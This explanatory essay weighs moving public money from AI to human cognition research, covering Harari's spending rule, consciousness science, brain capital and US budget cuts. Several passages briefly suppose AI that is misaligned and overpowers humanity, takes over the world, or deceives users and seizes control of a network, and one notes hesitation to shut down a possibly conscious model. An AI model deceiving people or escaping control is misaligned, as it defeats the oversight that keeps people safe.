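# Should public money move from AI to research on human cognition?

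## What would it mean to shift public money toward human cognition research?

Human cognition research seeks to understand, protect or raise people's mental abilities. Governments have long funded it for the sake of health, education and curiosity, and the spread of advanced AI has given some writers another reason to ask for more. In a book quoted in Heroic's *#611 AI vs. HC*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari proposes that people invest a dollar and a minute in human consciousness for every dollar and minute they invest in AI. Before a finance ministry could act on that rule, someone would have to decide which research to fund, because human cognition research includes work with quite different aims. They would also have to decide whose budget to cut, because cutting money that makes AI more powerful has different effects from cutting money that makes it safer.

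### Three aims with one name

Some of this research aims only to understand the mind. Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember and reason, neuroscientists study the brain, and a smaller group studies consciousness, asking why any of this comes with experience. One example is the Cell Atlas Network, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched through its BRAIN Initiative as one of two large projects to identify the brain's cell types and build tools for reaching them. According to Neuroscience News' *BRAIN Initiative Launches Major Data Release to Map Brain Cells*, earlier projects mapped the cells of a whole mouse brain and parts of the human brain by looking at which genes are active in single cells, and the network now aims to produce a comprehensive human atlas. Such work is slow. A related programme on the brain's wiring is expected to last ten years, according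 to its funding notice, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*. An atlas also doesn't make people cleverer or more careful by itself, because someone still has to use it to develop a treatment, a teaching method or, possibly, a machine.

Other work protects and trains abilities that people already have. It includes schooling, dementia prevention and, since chatbots became common, efforts to keep people's skills from fading while software does their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a clinical study in which doctors' unaided ability to detect tumours was about 6% lower three months after they began working with AI support. It also covers a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.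 One proposed remedy is the "reliance drill", an exercise an organisation runs to check whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. Another is teaching AI literacy, roughly the ability to use these tools to one's own benefit. Both cost far less than a brain atlas, and a hospital could start either this year, though how well they work depends heavily on the task and the people.

The most ambitious work tries to raise mental ability above what people now have, using drugs, implants or genetics. Advocates call this human intelligence amplification, or "strong" amplification when the aim is the level of the rarest geniuses or above. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, has a $2–4 million round for such projects in 2026. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), one of the people who will recommend grants asks for projects that might lead to strong amplification, and favours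 reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children, such as choosing among embryos or editing the genome. Because the money is private, the round is an example of this kind of project but not evidence of what a state would fund.

Removing lead, a metal that damages children's brains, protects cognitive ability but does not amplify it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey by tsvibt, a blogger who works on amplification, calls getting rid of lead poisoning an absolute priority but sets it aside because it would do little to raise humanity's maximum intelligence. The survey's target is people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. On a normal curve that is about one person in a trillion, so most likely nobody in a world of eight billion is at that level. Good sleep would not meet that target,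 but good sleep and clean pipes would both be major successes for a health ministry, which cares about the average citizen and the worst-off one. Evidence that a lead programme works is therefore no evidence that embryo selection will, and a budget for "human cognition" could go entirely to one aim after its supporters had argued for the other.

### What the AI terms mean

The case for hurrying rests on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning that broadly refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten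 broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

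A much more alarming definition comes from the side that wants amplification. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* defines "actual" AGI as a system with fluid intelligence and the means to improve itself, which together make it likely to take over the world soon after its creation. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 on Hendrycks's definition and one who expects it in 2050 on this definition may not disagree about anything, so a forecast date is of little use unless the definition is given too.

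Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, and its capability then makes matters worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes among its threat models Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably end in a loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the extreme case as AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

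An outcome like that would count as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is the obvious example, and Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* adds permanent global totalitarianism, which people would survive. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value. That is why people in this debate argue at length over a single percentage point and compare projects as different as a gene-editing laboratory and a treaty office.

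Comparisons of that kind belong to macrostrategy, the study of which present actions most affect humanity's long-term future. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, credits Bostrom with pioneering the field, which was a core interest of the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford. Its tools include differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The field is young and loosely defined. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* says that it has no single agreed name and that ranking problems requires judgement calls on deeply uncertain questions.

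### Why human minds come into it

How well people think could affect how well they design AI systems, judge their safety, regulate them, or refrain from building them. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an If Anyone Builds It page that recruits scientists and funders for intelligence amplification, argues that alignment looks far beyond what today's researchers can solve on the first critical try, but that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might have a chance. Smarter people might also write better treaties and professional rules, and if they made science move quickly without superhuman AI, there would be less excuse for rushing to build it. Some researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that worse decision-making skills could impair people's oversight of AI in critical sectors, though the report calls this highly speculative. But clever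 people are also the ones building AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) accepts as valid the objection that many additional geniuses would work on making AI more capable, and replies that a society which steers its geniuses that way has a problem it may need more brainpower to fix.

### Two trades

Whether to move money depends on its marginal value, which is the good that the next unit of money would do, rather than the average good of all the money spent so far. Another million dollars may do more good in a field with no record, if it has one excellent project that nobody will fund, than in a field with a strong record whose best projects already have funding.

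Proposals to pay for human cognition research out of AI money can mean either of two trades. One takes the money from AI capabilities spending, which makes AI systems more able. The other takes it from AI safety spending, which pays for research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Suppose that a million dollars lowers the risk from AI by *c* if it goes to human cognition research and by *s* if it goes to AI safety, and that it raises the risk by *k* if it goes to AI capabilities. Then:

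- moving the million from capabilities to cognition lowers the risk by *c* + *k*;
- moving it from safety to cognition lowers the risk by *c* − *s*.

If *k* is positive, moving the million from AI capabilities to cognition research lowers the risk even when *c* is zero, meaning the cognition research does nothing about AI. All of the benefit then comes from the cut, and the government could spend the million on roads with the same effect on the risk. Moving the million from AI safety to cognition research lowers the risk only if *c* is larger than *s*. Showing that the world spends too much on building AI therefore gives a reason to take money from capabilities, but not from safety. Anyone arguing for cutting AI safety has to compare safety and cognition research directly, at the margin.

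The calculation counts only risk. AI research may also bring medicines and economic growth, and a full calculation would count the loss of these benefits against cutting its funding.

It also matters what *k* is for public money, since most AI capabilities spending is private. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) present the Computing Research Association's case for more federal funding of AI research in the United States. They say the government cannot and should not compete with industry, and should support work that large companies cannot or will not do. Their open questions include how to interpret and explain a model's decisions, how to prevent attacks that make a model do harm, and how to align its behaviour with American values and ethics. Much of this is AI safety research. A minister who cut public funding for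 AI research to slow the technology down might mostly be cutting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while companies carried on as before.

That description is too simple for the whole budget. Taufer and colleagues, who speak for the people who would receive the money, also want new AI architectures and shared computing resources, which would make AI more capable. Some of the public money they ask for therefore has a positive *k*, and some of it is *s*. Anyone who proposes moving money from AI capabilities to cognition research has to specify which grants would be cut.

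### What the proposal needs to be true

A cut to AI capabilities spending could lower the risk from AI whatever the money bought next, provided that private firms did not simply make up the difference. For human cognition research itself to be a reason to move the money, as a way of lowering that risk, five claims have to hold:

1. A government can move the money, and the public budget in question is large enough to matter.
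2. The research works. It produces a real gain in understanding, in the protection of skills or in ability, and that gain reaches the people who make decisions about AI.
3. It works in time, before the systems arrive that it was supposed to help people handle.
4. It helps safety more than it speeds up AI.
5. It beats the use it displaces.

The case for the research depends on all five claims, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true about a third of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the chances are surely not independent and most of the claims are matters of degree. Even at long odds, the research might be worth funding if the possible gain in ability were very large.

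None of this weakens the other reasons for the research. A cell atlas that leads to a treatment for Alzheimer's disease is worth its cost whatever happens with AI, and a government may be right to fund it for that reason alone.

Each aim has a different weakness. Timing is not much of a problem for reliance drills, but at best they restore ordinary vigilance, and it is unclear how much that would help against a system that outthinks its overseers. The potential gains from reprogenetics are far larger, but they would arrive late. One reader of *New cause area*, a March 2026 post arguing that amplification should be funded, objected that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

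The fourth claim is the hardest to defend for basic research on the mind, because anyone can read the results, including AI developers. Taufer and colleagues present one example as a success. The US National Science Foundation funded Andrew Barto's research through several programmes, including cognitive science, and Barto shared computing's highest prize for reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward that they say is central to all major AI systems today. The same doubt applies to amplification. The advocate who wrote the essay on why it helps then wrote a second, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects ways it might increase the risk.

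On the fifth claim, *New cause area* says that a pause or slowdown of AI is "of course, the top priority" and that amplification is the way out humanity would still need in the long run. By that ranking, a government that paid for reprogenetics by cutting policy work that might slow AI would have its priorities backwards.

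## Who has proposed matching spending on AI with spending on the human mind?

Harari's rule is the most demanding of three public proposals for spending on the mind to keep up with spending on AI. Scientists who study consciousness have asked for a very small share of the world's research budgets. The World Economic Forum and the McKinsey Health Institute, a non-profit branch of the consultancy, want societies to invest in "brain capital", meaning healthy brains and the skills that depend on them. The money would pay for very different things, from theories of conscious experience to epilepsy drugs. None of the people behind these proposals asks to take the money from AI safety.

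### A dollar and a minute

Harari published the rule in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) and returned to it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Lessons for 2019, Or, How to Write a Global Story* (2018), a blogger's summary of the book, explains that he thought computing and biotechnology might make it possible to understand people better than they understand themselves, and that people would then leave many of their decisions to algorithms. A dictator could use the same tools to watch citizens and even manipulate them into loving him. These possibilities worried Harari more than machines escaping control. He wanted democracy to adapt and more investment in human consciousness, so that AI would not simply give more power to human stupidity.

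It is hard to say what that investment would buy. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019), Harari told the physicist Max Tegmark that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, while consciousness is the ability to feel things such as pain, pleasure and love. A programme that raised people's test scores would therefore miss his point. He is also wary of enhancement, so supporters of human intelligence amplification can't really count him as an ally. He told Tegmark that medicine that brings sick people up to normal health has a clear goal, but medicine that lifts people above normal could worsen inequality, and nobody knows what its goal should be.

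The remaining readings of Harari's rule are research and personal practice. In the podcast, he asked for as much time and energy to go into researching consciousness as into researching and developing intelligence, partly because AI systems might themselves turn out to be conscious. A science ministry could act on that. But Harari also meditates for two hours a day, according to Heroic, a self-improvement site that turns his rule into a personal audit of how much time and money people give to their phones and feeds, and how much to their own minds. A ministry could pay for meditation classes, but it is less clear what else it would do with this version. To justify the classes as a defence against AI, it would need evidence that they make a population harder to manipulate, and the rule comes with no such evidence.

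In a more recent talk, *The next 50 years*, Harari defines wisdom as the capacity to decide which goals are worth pursuing. He argues that when one resource becomes cheap, another becomes the bottleneck, and that because AI is making intelligence cheap, the judgement to use it well will be scarce. He also criticises AI companies for spending, by his unsourced estimate, about a hundred dollars on making their systems more powerful for every dollar they spend on safety. He wants them to rebalance towards safety while humanity cultivates wisdom, so his argument does not support cutting spending on AI safety.

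The arguments about manipulation and bottlenecks don't explain why the ratio should be one to one. Harari's rule matches total spending, but there is no reason to expect that when the totals are equal, the next dollar will do equal good in both fields. In a 2023 post at Econlib, the economist Pierre Lemieux put the cost of training the model behind ChatGPT at perhaps $100 million. Harari's rule would require spending another $100 million on consciousness research to match that one model. Whether the field could use the money well depends on how many trained researchers and good experiments it has, not on the price of a training run.

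The rule also fits poorly with Harari's estimate that companies spend $1 on safety for every $100 on capabilities. Matching the capabilities spending would give consciousness $100 and leave safety with $1. He surely doesn't want that, since he asks for more safety in the same talk. It seems fairer to read the ratio as a memorable way of saying that people neglect their minds.

Harari would probably not try to derive a better ratio. Tegmark asked him to compare a calamity that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Tegmark credited the comparison to Bostrom, and it underlies much of the case for giving existential risk priority. Harari replied that people don't understand consciousness well enough to begin such calculations, and that he suspects experience can't be added and subtracted. He may be right, but then a finance ministry can't derive a budget from his concern, and a ratio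 of one to one is as arbitrary as one to ten.

Lemieux's post is the most useful criticism of Harari here, although it answers a different proposal. Harari argued in *The Economist* that AI needs a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Lemieux shares much of Harari's worry. He describes two races, one to create something similar to intelligence and one to educate the mass of people so that they don't "fall prey to snake-oil peddlers and tyrants". He expects a bleak future if the first finishes before the second. His argument is close to Harari's idea, with education in place of consciousness, and education has the advantage that governments already know how to fund it.

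Lemieux and Harari disagree about the role of the state. Lemieux thinks that a government in control of AI might use it against disobedient citizens, and that the risk is much lower if individuals, companies and other institutions can share the technology freely. His objection also applies to public spending on consciousness, because a government that pays to develop its citizens' minds also gets to decide what a developed mind looks like. Harari himself feared a state that shapes minds. Grants to independent researchers would avoid most of this problem, unlike a national programme of mental training.

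### Finding out whether machines are conscious

In an open letter published on 26 April 2023, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science, whose members work on formal models of consciousness, asked technology companies, scientists and society to speed up research on consciousness. It did not name a sum. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, signed the letter. A better-known letter had called for a pause in giant AI experiments a month earlier, but the association took no position on a pause.

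The signatories took conscious AI seriously as a possibility because artificial neural networks already borrow from the architecture of animal brains, and they thought it inevitable that developers would copy more of it. But nobody can currently tell whether a given machine is conscious. Consciousness research has more than thirty theories and models, and researchers developed their methods mostly on people and other animals. A person can report what she feels, and a doctor can compare her brain activity with that of other people, but a chatbot that has learned from human writing can produce a moving report of its feelings whether or not it has any. The signatories therefore wanted mathematical tools that describe how consciousness relates to physical systems in general, so that researchers could apply them to computers as well as brains.

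The answer matters largely for ethical reasons. Tegmark told Harari that for years people had assured him it was fine to boil lobsters alive because they felt nothing. By his account, a study then found that lobsters do feel pain, and Switzerland banned the practice. He fears that people will make the same convenient mistake about machines, which could create enormous suffering without anyone knowing. The opposite mistake would also do harm if courts and companies began to protect the interests of systems that have none.

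The signatories also wrote that consciousness would probably give AI systems new capabilities, which would change what society can do to control them. In September 2023 the association's leaders followed with a paper for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. It covers legal and ethical questions as well as safety, and considers how the public might react. The leaders came closest to a budget request in that paper, where they pointed to an "extreme asymmetry in expenditure" and argued that a very small redistribution of global research budgets would transform the funding of consciousness science.

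That is a better argument for funding than Harari's ratio because it considers the effect of additional money: the field is so small that a modest sum would make a large difference. However, the association's published conclusion doesn't specify whose research would lose the money, and even a large increase in funding could leave the field with forty theories and no answer.

Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth took up that problem in *Consciousness science: where are we, where are we going, and what if we get there?* (2025). They think rapid advances in AI make the work more urgent, but much of the paper is about how the science should be done. One method they favour is adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment whose result should count against one of the theories. They also expect the research to benefit medicine, animal welfare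 and ethical decisions about the beginning and end of life.

The safety claim is the weak part of the scientists' case because of Harari's distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He thinks it at least feasible that a machine could solve every problem better than people do and feel nothing. If so, a test for consciousness would reveal little about how dangerous a system is, because one with no inner life could still deceive its users or seize control of a network. The test would matter more for deciding what people owe to AI systems. It could even make safety work harder, since researchers who believed a model could suffer might hesitate to shut it down or retrain it.

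Organisations can take some precautions before consciousness is better understood. *Principles for responsible AI consciousness research* (2025) recommends that those doing the most advanced AI research publicly commit to a set of principles now, even if they have no interest in consciousness, because they are the most likely to build a conscious system by accident. This would cost very little and would not require a government to move any money. But a company that promises to be careful with conscious systems will eventually need a way to recognise one, so the commitments make consciousness research more useful.

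### Brain capital

The third proposal is much closer to ordinary health and education policy. The World Economic Forum's *The Human Advantage* (2026), which the McKinsey Health Institute developed, divides brain capital into brain health and brain skills. Brain health means that the brain functions well, and it includes preventing and treating mental, neurological and substance use disorders. Brain skills include analytical thinking, resilience, empathy and technological literacy. Some money would go to brain mapping and brain–computer interfaces, but most of the programme would protect and train abilities that people already have or could ordinarily develop. It includes prenatal care, preschools, medicines for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and training for community health workers in countries with few psychiatrists.

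The Forum wants investment in the human mind to have "comparable urgency and resources" to the advance of AI. McKinsey made the same argument to business readers in Fortune's *AI makes human intelligence more important not less* (2026), predicting that the winners of the AI era will invest as ambitiously in brain capital as in technology. In *The Pope's AI Warning*, published in Canada's *Globe and Mail*, Jabalpurwala and Nevin urge nations to invest in brain capital alongside AI infrastructure. None of them specifies an amount or proposes cutting spending on AI. The Forum expects the money to come from public budgets, philanthropy and private investors, with tools such as loan guarantees and bonds that pay out when a programme meets its targets. It cites the early markets for wind and solar power as a model.

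The Forum presents brain capital as a complement to AI. It argues that companies that invest in their staff's brains would get more out of the technology, and so would whole societies. It worries about AI's effects on jobs, mental well-being and social connection, and makes no claim about loss of control or extinction. Its proposal doesn't slow AI down, so the risk reduction from slowing AI in the earlier calculation would be zero. If the proposal worked as its sponsors hope, companies might adopt AI faster.

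Its best-known figure, $6.2 trillion, is an estimate of what the world could gain and not a request for funds. The estimate comes from the McKinsey Health Institute's *The new case for brain health* (2025), an analysis done with the Clinton Health Access Initiative. eMHIC's *McKinsey Highlights Brain Health as a Driver of Health and Economic Growth* describes its basis as global epidemiological and economic modelling. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

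1. Cost-effective ways to prevent and treat brain disorders already exist, but most people in poorer countries who need them go without.
2. If governments and health systems extended them widely, the world would avoid 267 million disability-adjusted life years by 2050. This unit adds the years people lose to early death to the years they live with illness or disability.
3. Healthier people work more and produce more, which adds up to $6.2 trillion to the world's cumulative GDP.

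Dividing the $6.2 trillion by the healthy years gained gives about $23,000 of output per year, a plausible figure. Spread evenly over 25 years, the gain is about $250 billion a year, which is a large sum for health ministries but only roughly a quarter of one percent of a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion. The $6.2 trillion is also an upper estimate, and the Forum gives no total cost to compare it with. The total also depends on what is counted. In Health Policy Watch's *Putting the 'Brain Economy' on the Map of Global Health Priorities*, Lucy Pérez, who co-leads the McKinsey institute, gives a figure of $26 trillion, of which close to $12 trillion would come from healthier employees. The calculation behind the $6.2 trillion does not measure any change in the risk from AI.

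Eyre, Mendonca and Tonar use the same figures to make a more combative argument in *Invertir en la salud cerebral* (2026). (Harris Eyre advised the McKinsey institute on the Forum's report, so the two publications rely on one estimate.) They accuse both AI's optimists and its pessimists of short-sightedness for assuming that humanity's future depends mainly, perhaps only, on what happens with AI. They argue that the human abilities on which every system relies are meanwhile deteriorating. Eyre, Dawson and colleagues had already proposed a "Brain Deal" to accompany the spread of AI in *Upgrading Our Societal Operating System* (2023).

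The authors overstate some of the evidence for the deterioration. They compare the quarter of the global disease burden that comes from brain disorders with the 2% of government health budgets that goes to mental health. But the quarter includes strokes and neurological diseases such as dementia, which hospitals treat out of other budgets. They also describe cognitive abilities as in free fall, but the OECD survey they cite found that adult literacy either fell or only stagnated in most participating countries. Although they blame AI for these trends, the OECD collected its data in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long, so AI can't explain much of that decline. Newer studies of how AI affects thinking are better evidence on that point.

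The Forum has firmer evidence for early childhood programmes. It cites preschool programmes in the United States with annual returns of 7% or more, and a Jamaican study in which children who received high-quality early stimulation earned 25% more twenty years later. Blagoeva, a newsletter writer, raises a different objection in *The World Economic Forum & McKinsey Publish "The Human Advantage"*, warning against reducing people to brain capital at all. She has a point about the headline GDP figure, since a retired woman who keeps her memory may add little to it. The count of healthy years does include her, though.

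The authors' boldest claim is that investing in human ingenuity is always a winning bet, because the return does not depend on the fate of the AI industry. That seems nearly right for health spending in an ordinary future. But they also assume that human work will keep its value through qualities that machines can't replicate, such as judgement, empathy and curiosity. The Forum's own survey of more than a thousand employers only partly supports this assumption. Empathy is among the ten most important skills today but not among the ten that employers want for the future, a list headed by AI and big data. If machines come to match people in these qualities, healthier people would still be better off, but they would add less to GDP than the model predicts.

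If advanced AI kills everyone before 2050, as pessimists fear, spending on brain capital, such as preschools, will bring no return. A pessimist could therefore accept every figure in the case for brain capital and still think the next million dollars should go to AI safety.

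## How much is spent now, and how much of it could a government move?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* in Tom's Hardware. The part of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that funds psychology and the other social sciences had $150 million in 2025. The companies' figure is almost 5,000 times as large, which helps explain the appeal of a rule like Harari's. But the comparison is of little use to a finance minister, who controls only the $150 million.

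### The sums

The Pentagon appears to have the largest public AI budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the US administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The administration put the request in a package meant for reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Civilian research gets far less. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from the universities' association AAU, puts NSF's annual spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million, so even one agency's total varies by source.

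Money for research on the mind is spread across several programs. NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) funds cognitive science but also economics. By its own figures, NIH's BRAIN Initiative had about $321 million in 2025, less than half of its 2023 budget. The NIH institutes for mental health, neurology and ageing get much more. Their 2026 funding totals $9.7 billion, based on the tables in COSSA's *The President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for Social and Behavioral Science* (2026), an analysis by an association that lobbies for these fields. Much of that money pays for work on diseases such as dementia and depression, so it mostly protects abilities rather than raising them.

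The European Commission plans to spend €1 billion a year on AI through two EU programmes, according to its *European approach to artificial intelligence*. The EU's best-known brain programme, the Human Brain Project, cost about €607 million over ten years and ended in 2023. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky projects, has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to find mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave. It also has a £69 million programme on devices that interface with the brain. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in its 2025 call for technical AI safety research.

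| Budget | Amount | Year | Whose money | Limits on comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four large AI companies | about $725 billion | 2026, planned | Private | Worldwide; includes some projects unrelated to AI | Tom's Hardware |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 2027, requested | Public | One-off; not enacted | MeriTalk |
| NSF research on AI | $655 million | 2027, requested | Public | One agency; overlaps with other topics | NSF |
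| EU programmes for AI | €1 billion a year | Current plan | Public | Includes deployment as well as research | European Commission |
| NIH institutes for mental health, neurology and ageing | $9.7 billion | 2026 | Public | Much of it for diseases | COSSA |
| NIH BRAIN Initiative | about $321 million | 2025 | Public | Overlaps with the NIH institutes | NIH BRAIN Initiative |
| NSF social and behavioural sciences (SBE) | $150 million | 2025 | Public | Includes economics; leaves out a statistics centre | NSF |
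| EU Human Brain Project | about €607 million | 2013–2023 | Mostly public | Ten-year total; finished | European Commission |
| UK brain-interface programme | £69 million | Multi-year | Public | Total for the whole programme | ARIA |
| UK Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | Multi-year | Public | Total for the whole programme | ARIA |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | 2023 | Public | Starting money, not an annual budget | UK government |
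| Open Philanthropy's AI safety call | about $40 million | 2025 | Private | One call by one funder | Open Philanthropy |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because some are plans, some are requests that a legislature may refuse, and several cover more than one year. But the differences in size are too large for better accounting to remove. One percent of the Pentagon's request would be $460 million, about three times SBE's budget for 2025. The AI safety programmes are so small that a government seeking an extra billion dollars for brain research could close all the public ones in the table and still be well short. Taking money from safety is therefore a poor way to fund human cognition research on a large scale, regardless of which does more good.

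### Taxes, rules and budgets

A government can tax or restrict Microsoft's spending on data centres, but it cannot tell the company to hire neuroscientists with the money instead, because the money belongs to the company and its shareholders. A tax and a restriction have different effects.

If governments jointly imposed a 0.1% levy on the four companies' capital spending, it would raise about $725 million a year at the planned level of spending, nearly five times SBE's 2025 budget. The levy would do almost nothing to slow AI, because an extra dollar on every $1,000 spent on a data centre is unlikely to stop a company from building it. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the levy could fund cognition research and so bring its benefit *c*, whatever that is, but the benefit *k* from slowing AI would be close to zero.

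A strict limit on new data centres, by contrast, would slow AI if it worked, but it would raise no money. Companies could return their unspent cash to shareholders or put it into something else. A heavy tax might slow AI somewhat and raise some money. But the more it discouraged AI spending, the less revenue it would bring in, so a research programme that depended on it would lose income as AI spending fell. A country acting alone would also risk companies building in other countries.

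Public AI budgets are easier to move, but cutting them could also cut safety research, and some of NSF's AI money goes to social science. NSF's breakdown of AI funding by directorate lists $12.4 million for SBE, its social science directorate, in one year and $15 million in another. These are small parts of totals above $600 million, but closing SBE would still remove some AI research along with the psychology research.

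The Pentagon's $46 billion is a better candidate because it is large and meant for computing infrastructure. But it is a request, so rejecting it would not free $46 billion for other uses. Congress would still have to vote for the brain research separately, in a different bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has twelve subcommittees, and defence, NSF and NIH each fall under a different one. A senator who wants to move money from military computing to neuroscience therefore has to persuade one subcommittee to give up money so that another can spend it.

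### American money is moving the other way

The April 2026 budget request would cut NSF's discretionary funding by about 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and leave SBE with no funding. NSF called this a "close-out" of the directorate. It said it would move SBE's staff to other parts of the agency, along with any continuing grants that fit the administration's priorities, "such as in behavioral and cognitive science". Some research on thinking might therefore survive, but without its own budget and under officials with other duties.

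*FY27 Science Budget* (Finkelstein, 2026) describes the administration's view that federal research money is spread too thinly and should go to a few strategic areas, the first of which includes AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. A White House spokesman said the administration wanted American dominance in cutting-edge technologies, "not in ideologically driven social sciences" (quoted in Riddle, 2026, *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science*). That may be a reason to reject particular grants, but it is a weak reason to close the main civilian funder of research on how people reason and learn. The spokesman's concern with technology could even be a reason to fund this research. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist whom Riddle interviewed, said that almost all the ways AI can go wrong arise where people and AI meet.

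The request would cut NSF's computing directorate by 63%, from $933 million to $346 million, so it is not simply a transfer from research on minds to research on machines. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that even the accounts NSF is supposed to put first, including AI, would shrink. AI's share would still rise, to about a sixth of a much smaller discretionary budget. Neuroscience is also on the list of priorities, inside a $249 million line for biotechnology. The plan favours research that might lead to a technology, including some research on the brain.

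The request would take more money from research on the mind outside SBE than from SBE itself, though SBE gets most of the attention. In COSSA's tables, the three NIH institutes for mental health, neurology and ageing would together lose $876 million, nearly six times SBE's whole budget. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funds research on how children learn, would lose two-thirds of its $790 million. These cuts are probably more important than those to SBE for anyone whose main aim is to protect and train ordinary mental abilities.

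SBE matters because it provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) gives a broader figure, more than 60% of all US social and psychological research in ordinary times, including cognitive neuroscience. That figure needs a narrower reading, since $150 million could not be 60% of a field that also draws on NIH's billions. Psychologists who study how people judge evidence have fewer places to apply for funding than those with a treatment for depression, who can apply to NIH.

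Published figures for SBE's budget differ. Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* puts its grants at $247 million a year. NSF's figure of $150 million excludes a statistics centre that belonged to the directorate, but adding the centre's $74 million brings the total to only $224 million. The $247 million may be from an earlier year, before the recent cuts.

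### What Congress decided, and what the agency did

Congress had already refused one round of cuts. The administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, and Congress gave it $8.75 billion. In the report accompanying the January 2026 law, Congress told NSF not to cut SBE by more than 5%, according to the lawsuit that Common Dreams quotes.

NSF's current plan for 2026 gives the social sciences 40% less than the 2024 budget did, even though the research account that funds them is the same size, at $7,176.5 million, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*, a newsletter on science policy. NSF's directorate for technology and partnerships with industry gets 46% more. The six traditional research directorates lose $860 million in all. Widder attributes only about a third of that loss to the technology directorate's gain. Most of the rest goes to polar programmes, administration and research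 that crosses disciplines.

Grants fell faster than the budget figures suggest. By 28 May 2026 NSF had made only seven SBE awards, according to a count by the advocacy group Grant Witness that Riddle reports, compared with hundreds in a normal year. In August NSF announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities, but The Transmitter found none for SBE. By November, according to the lawsuit, the agency had sent home the university scientists who worked there on assignment and reassigned nearly all the permanent staff.

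Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that NSF also withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Two sources told the newspaper that the administration wanted to use the money for other priorities, including AI and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds*. NSF's spokesman said the foundation had moved the funds to its own priorities, in line with the administration's wider initiatives. It is unknown how much of the money will go to AI, and nobody has shown that all of it came from research on people.

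For fiscal 2027, Congress had settled nothing by late November:

- The House Appropriations Committee adopted its science bill in May by 32 votes to 28, as Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports. The bill would give NSF $7 billion, a cut of 20%. Neither the bill nor its report mentions the plan to close SBE, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*.
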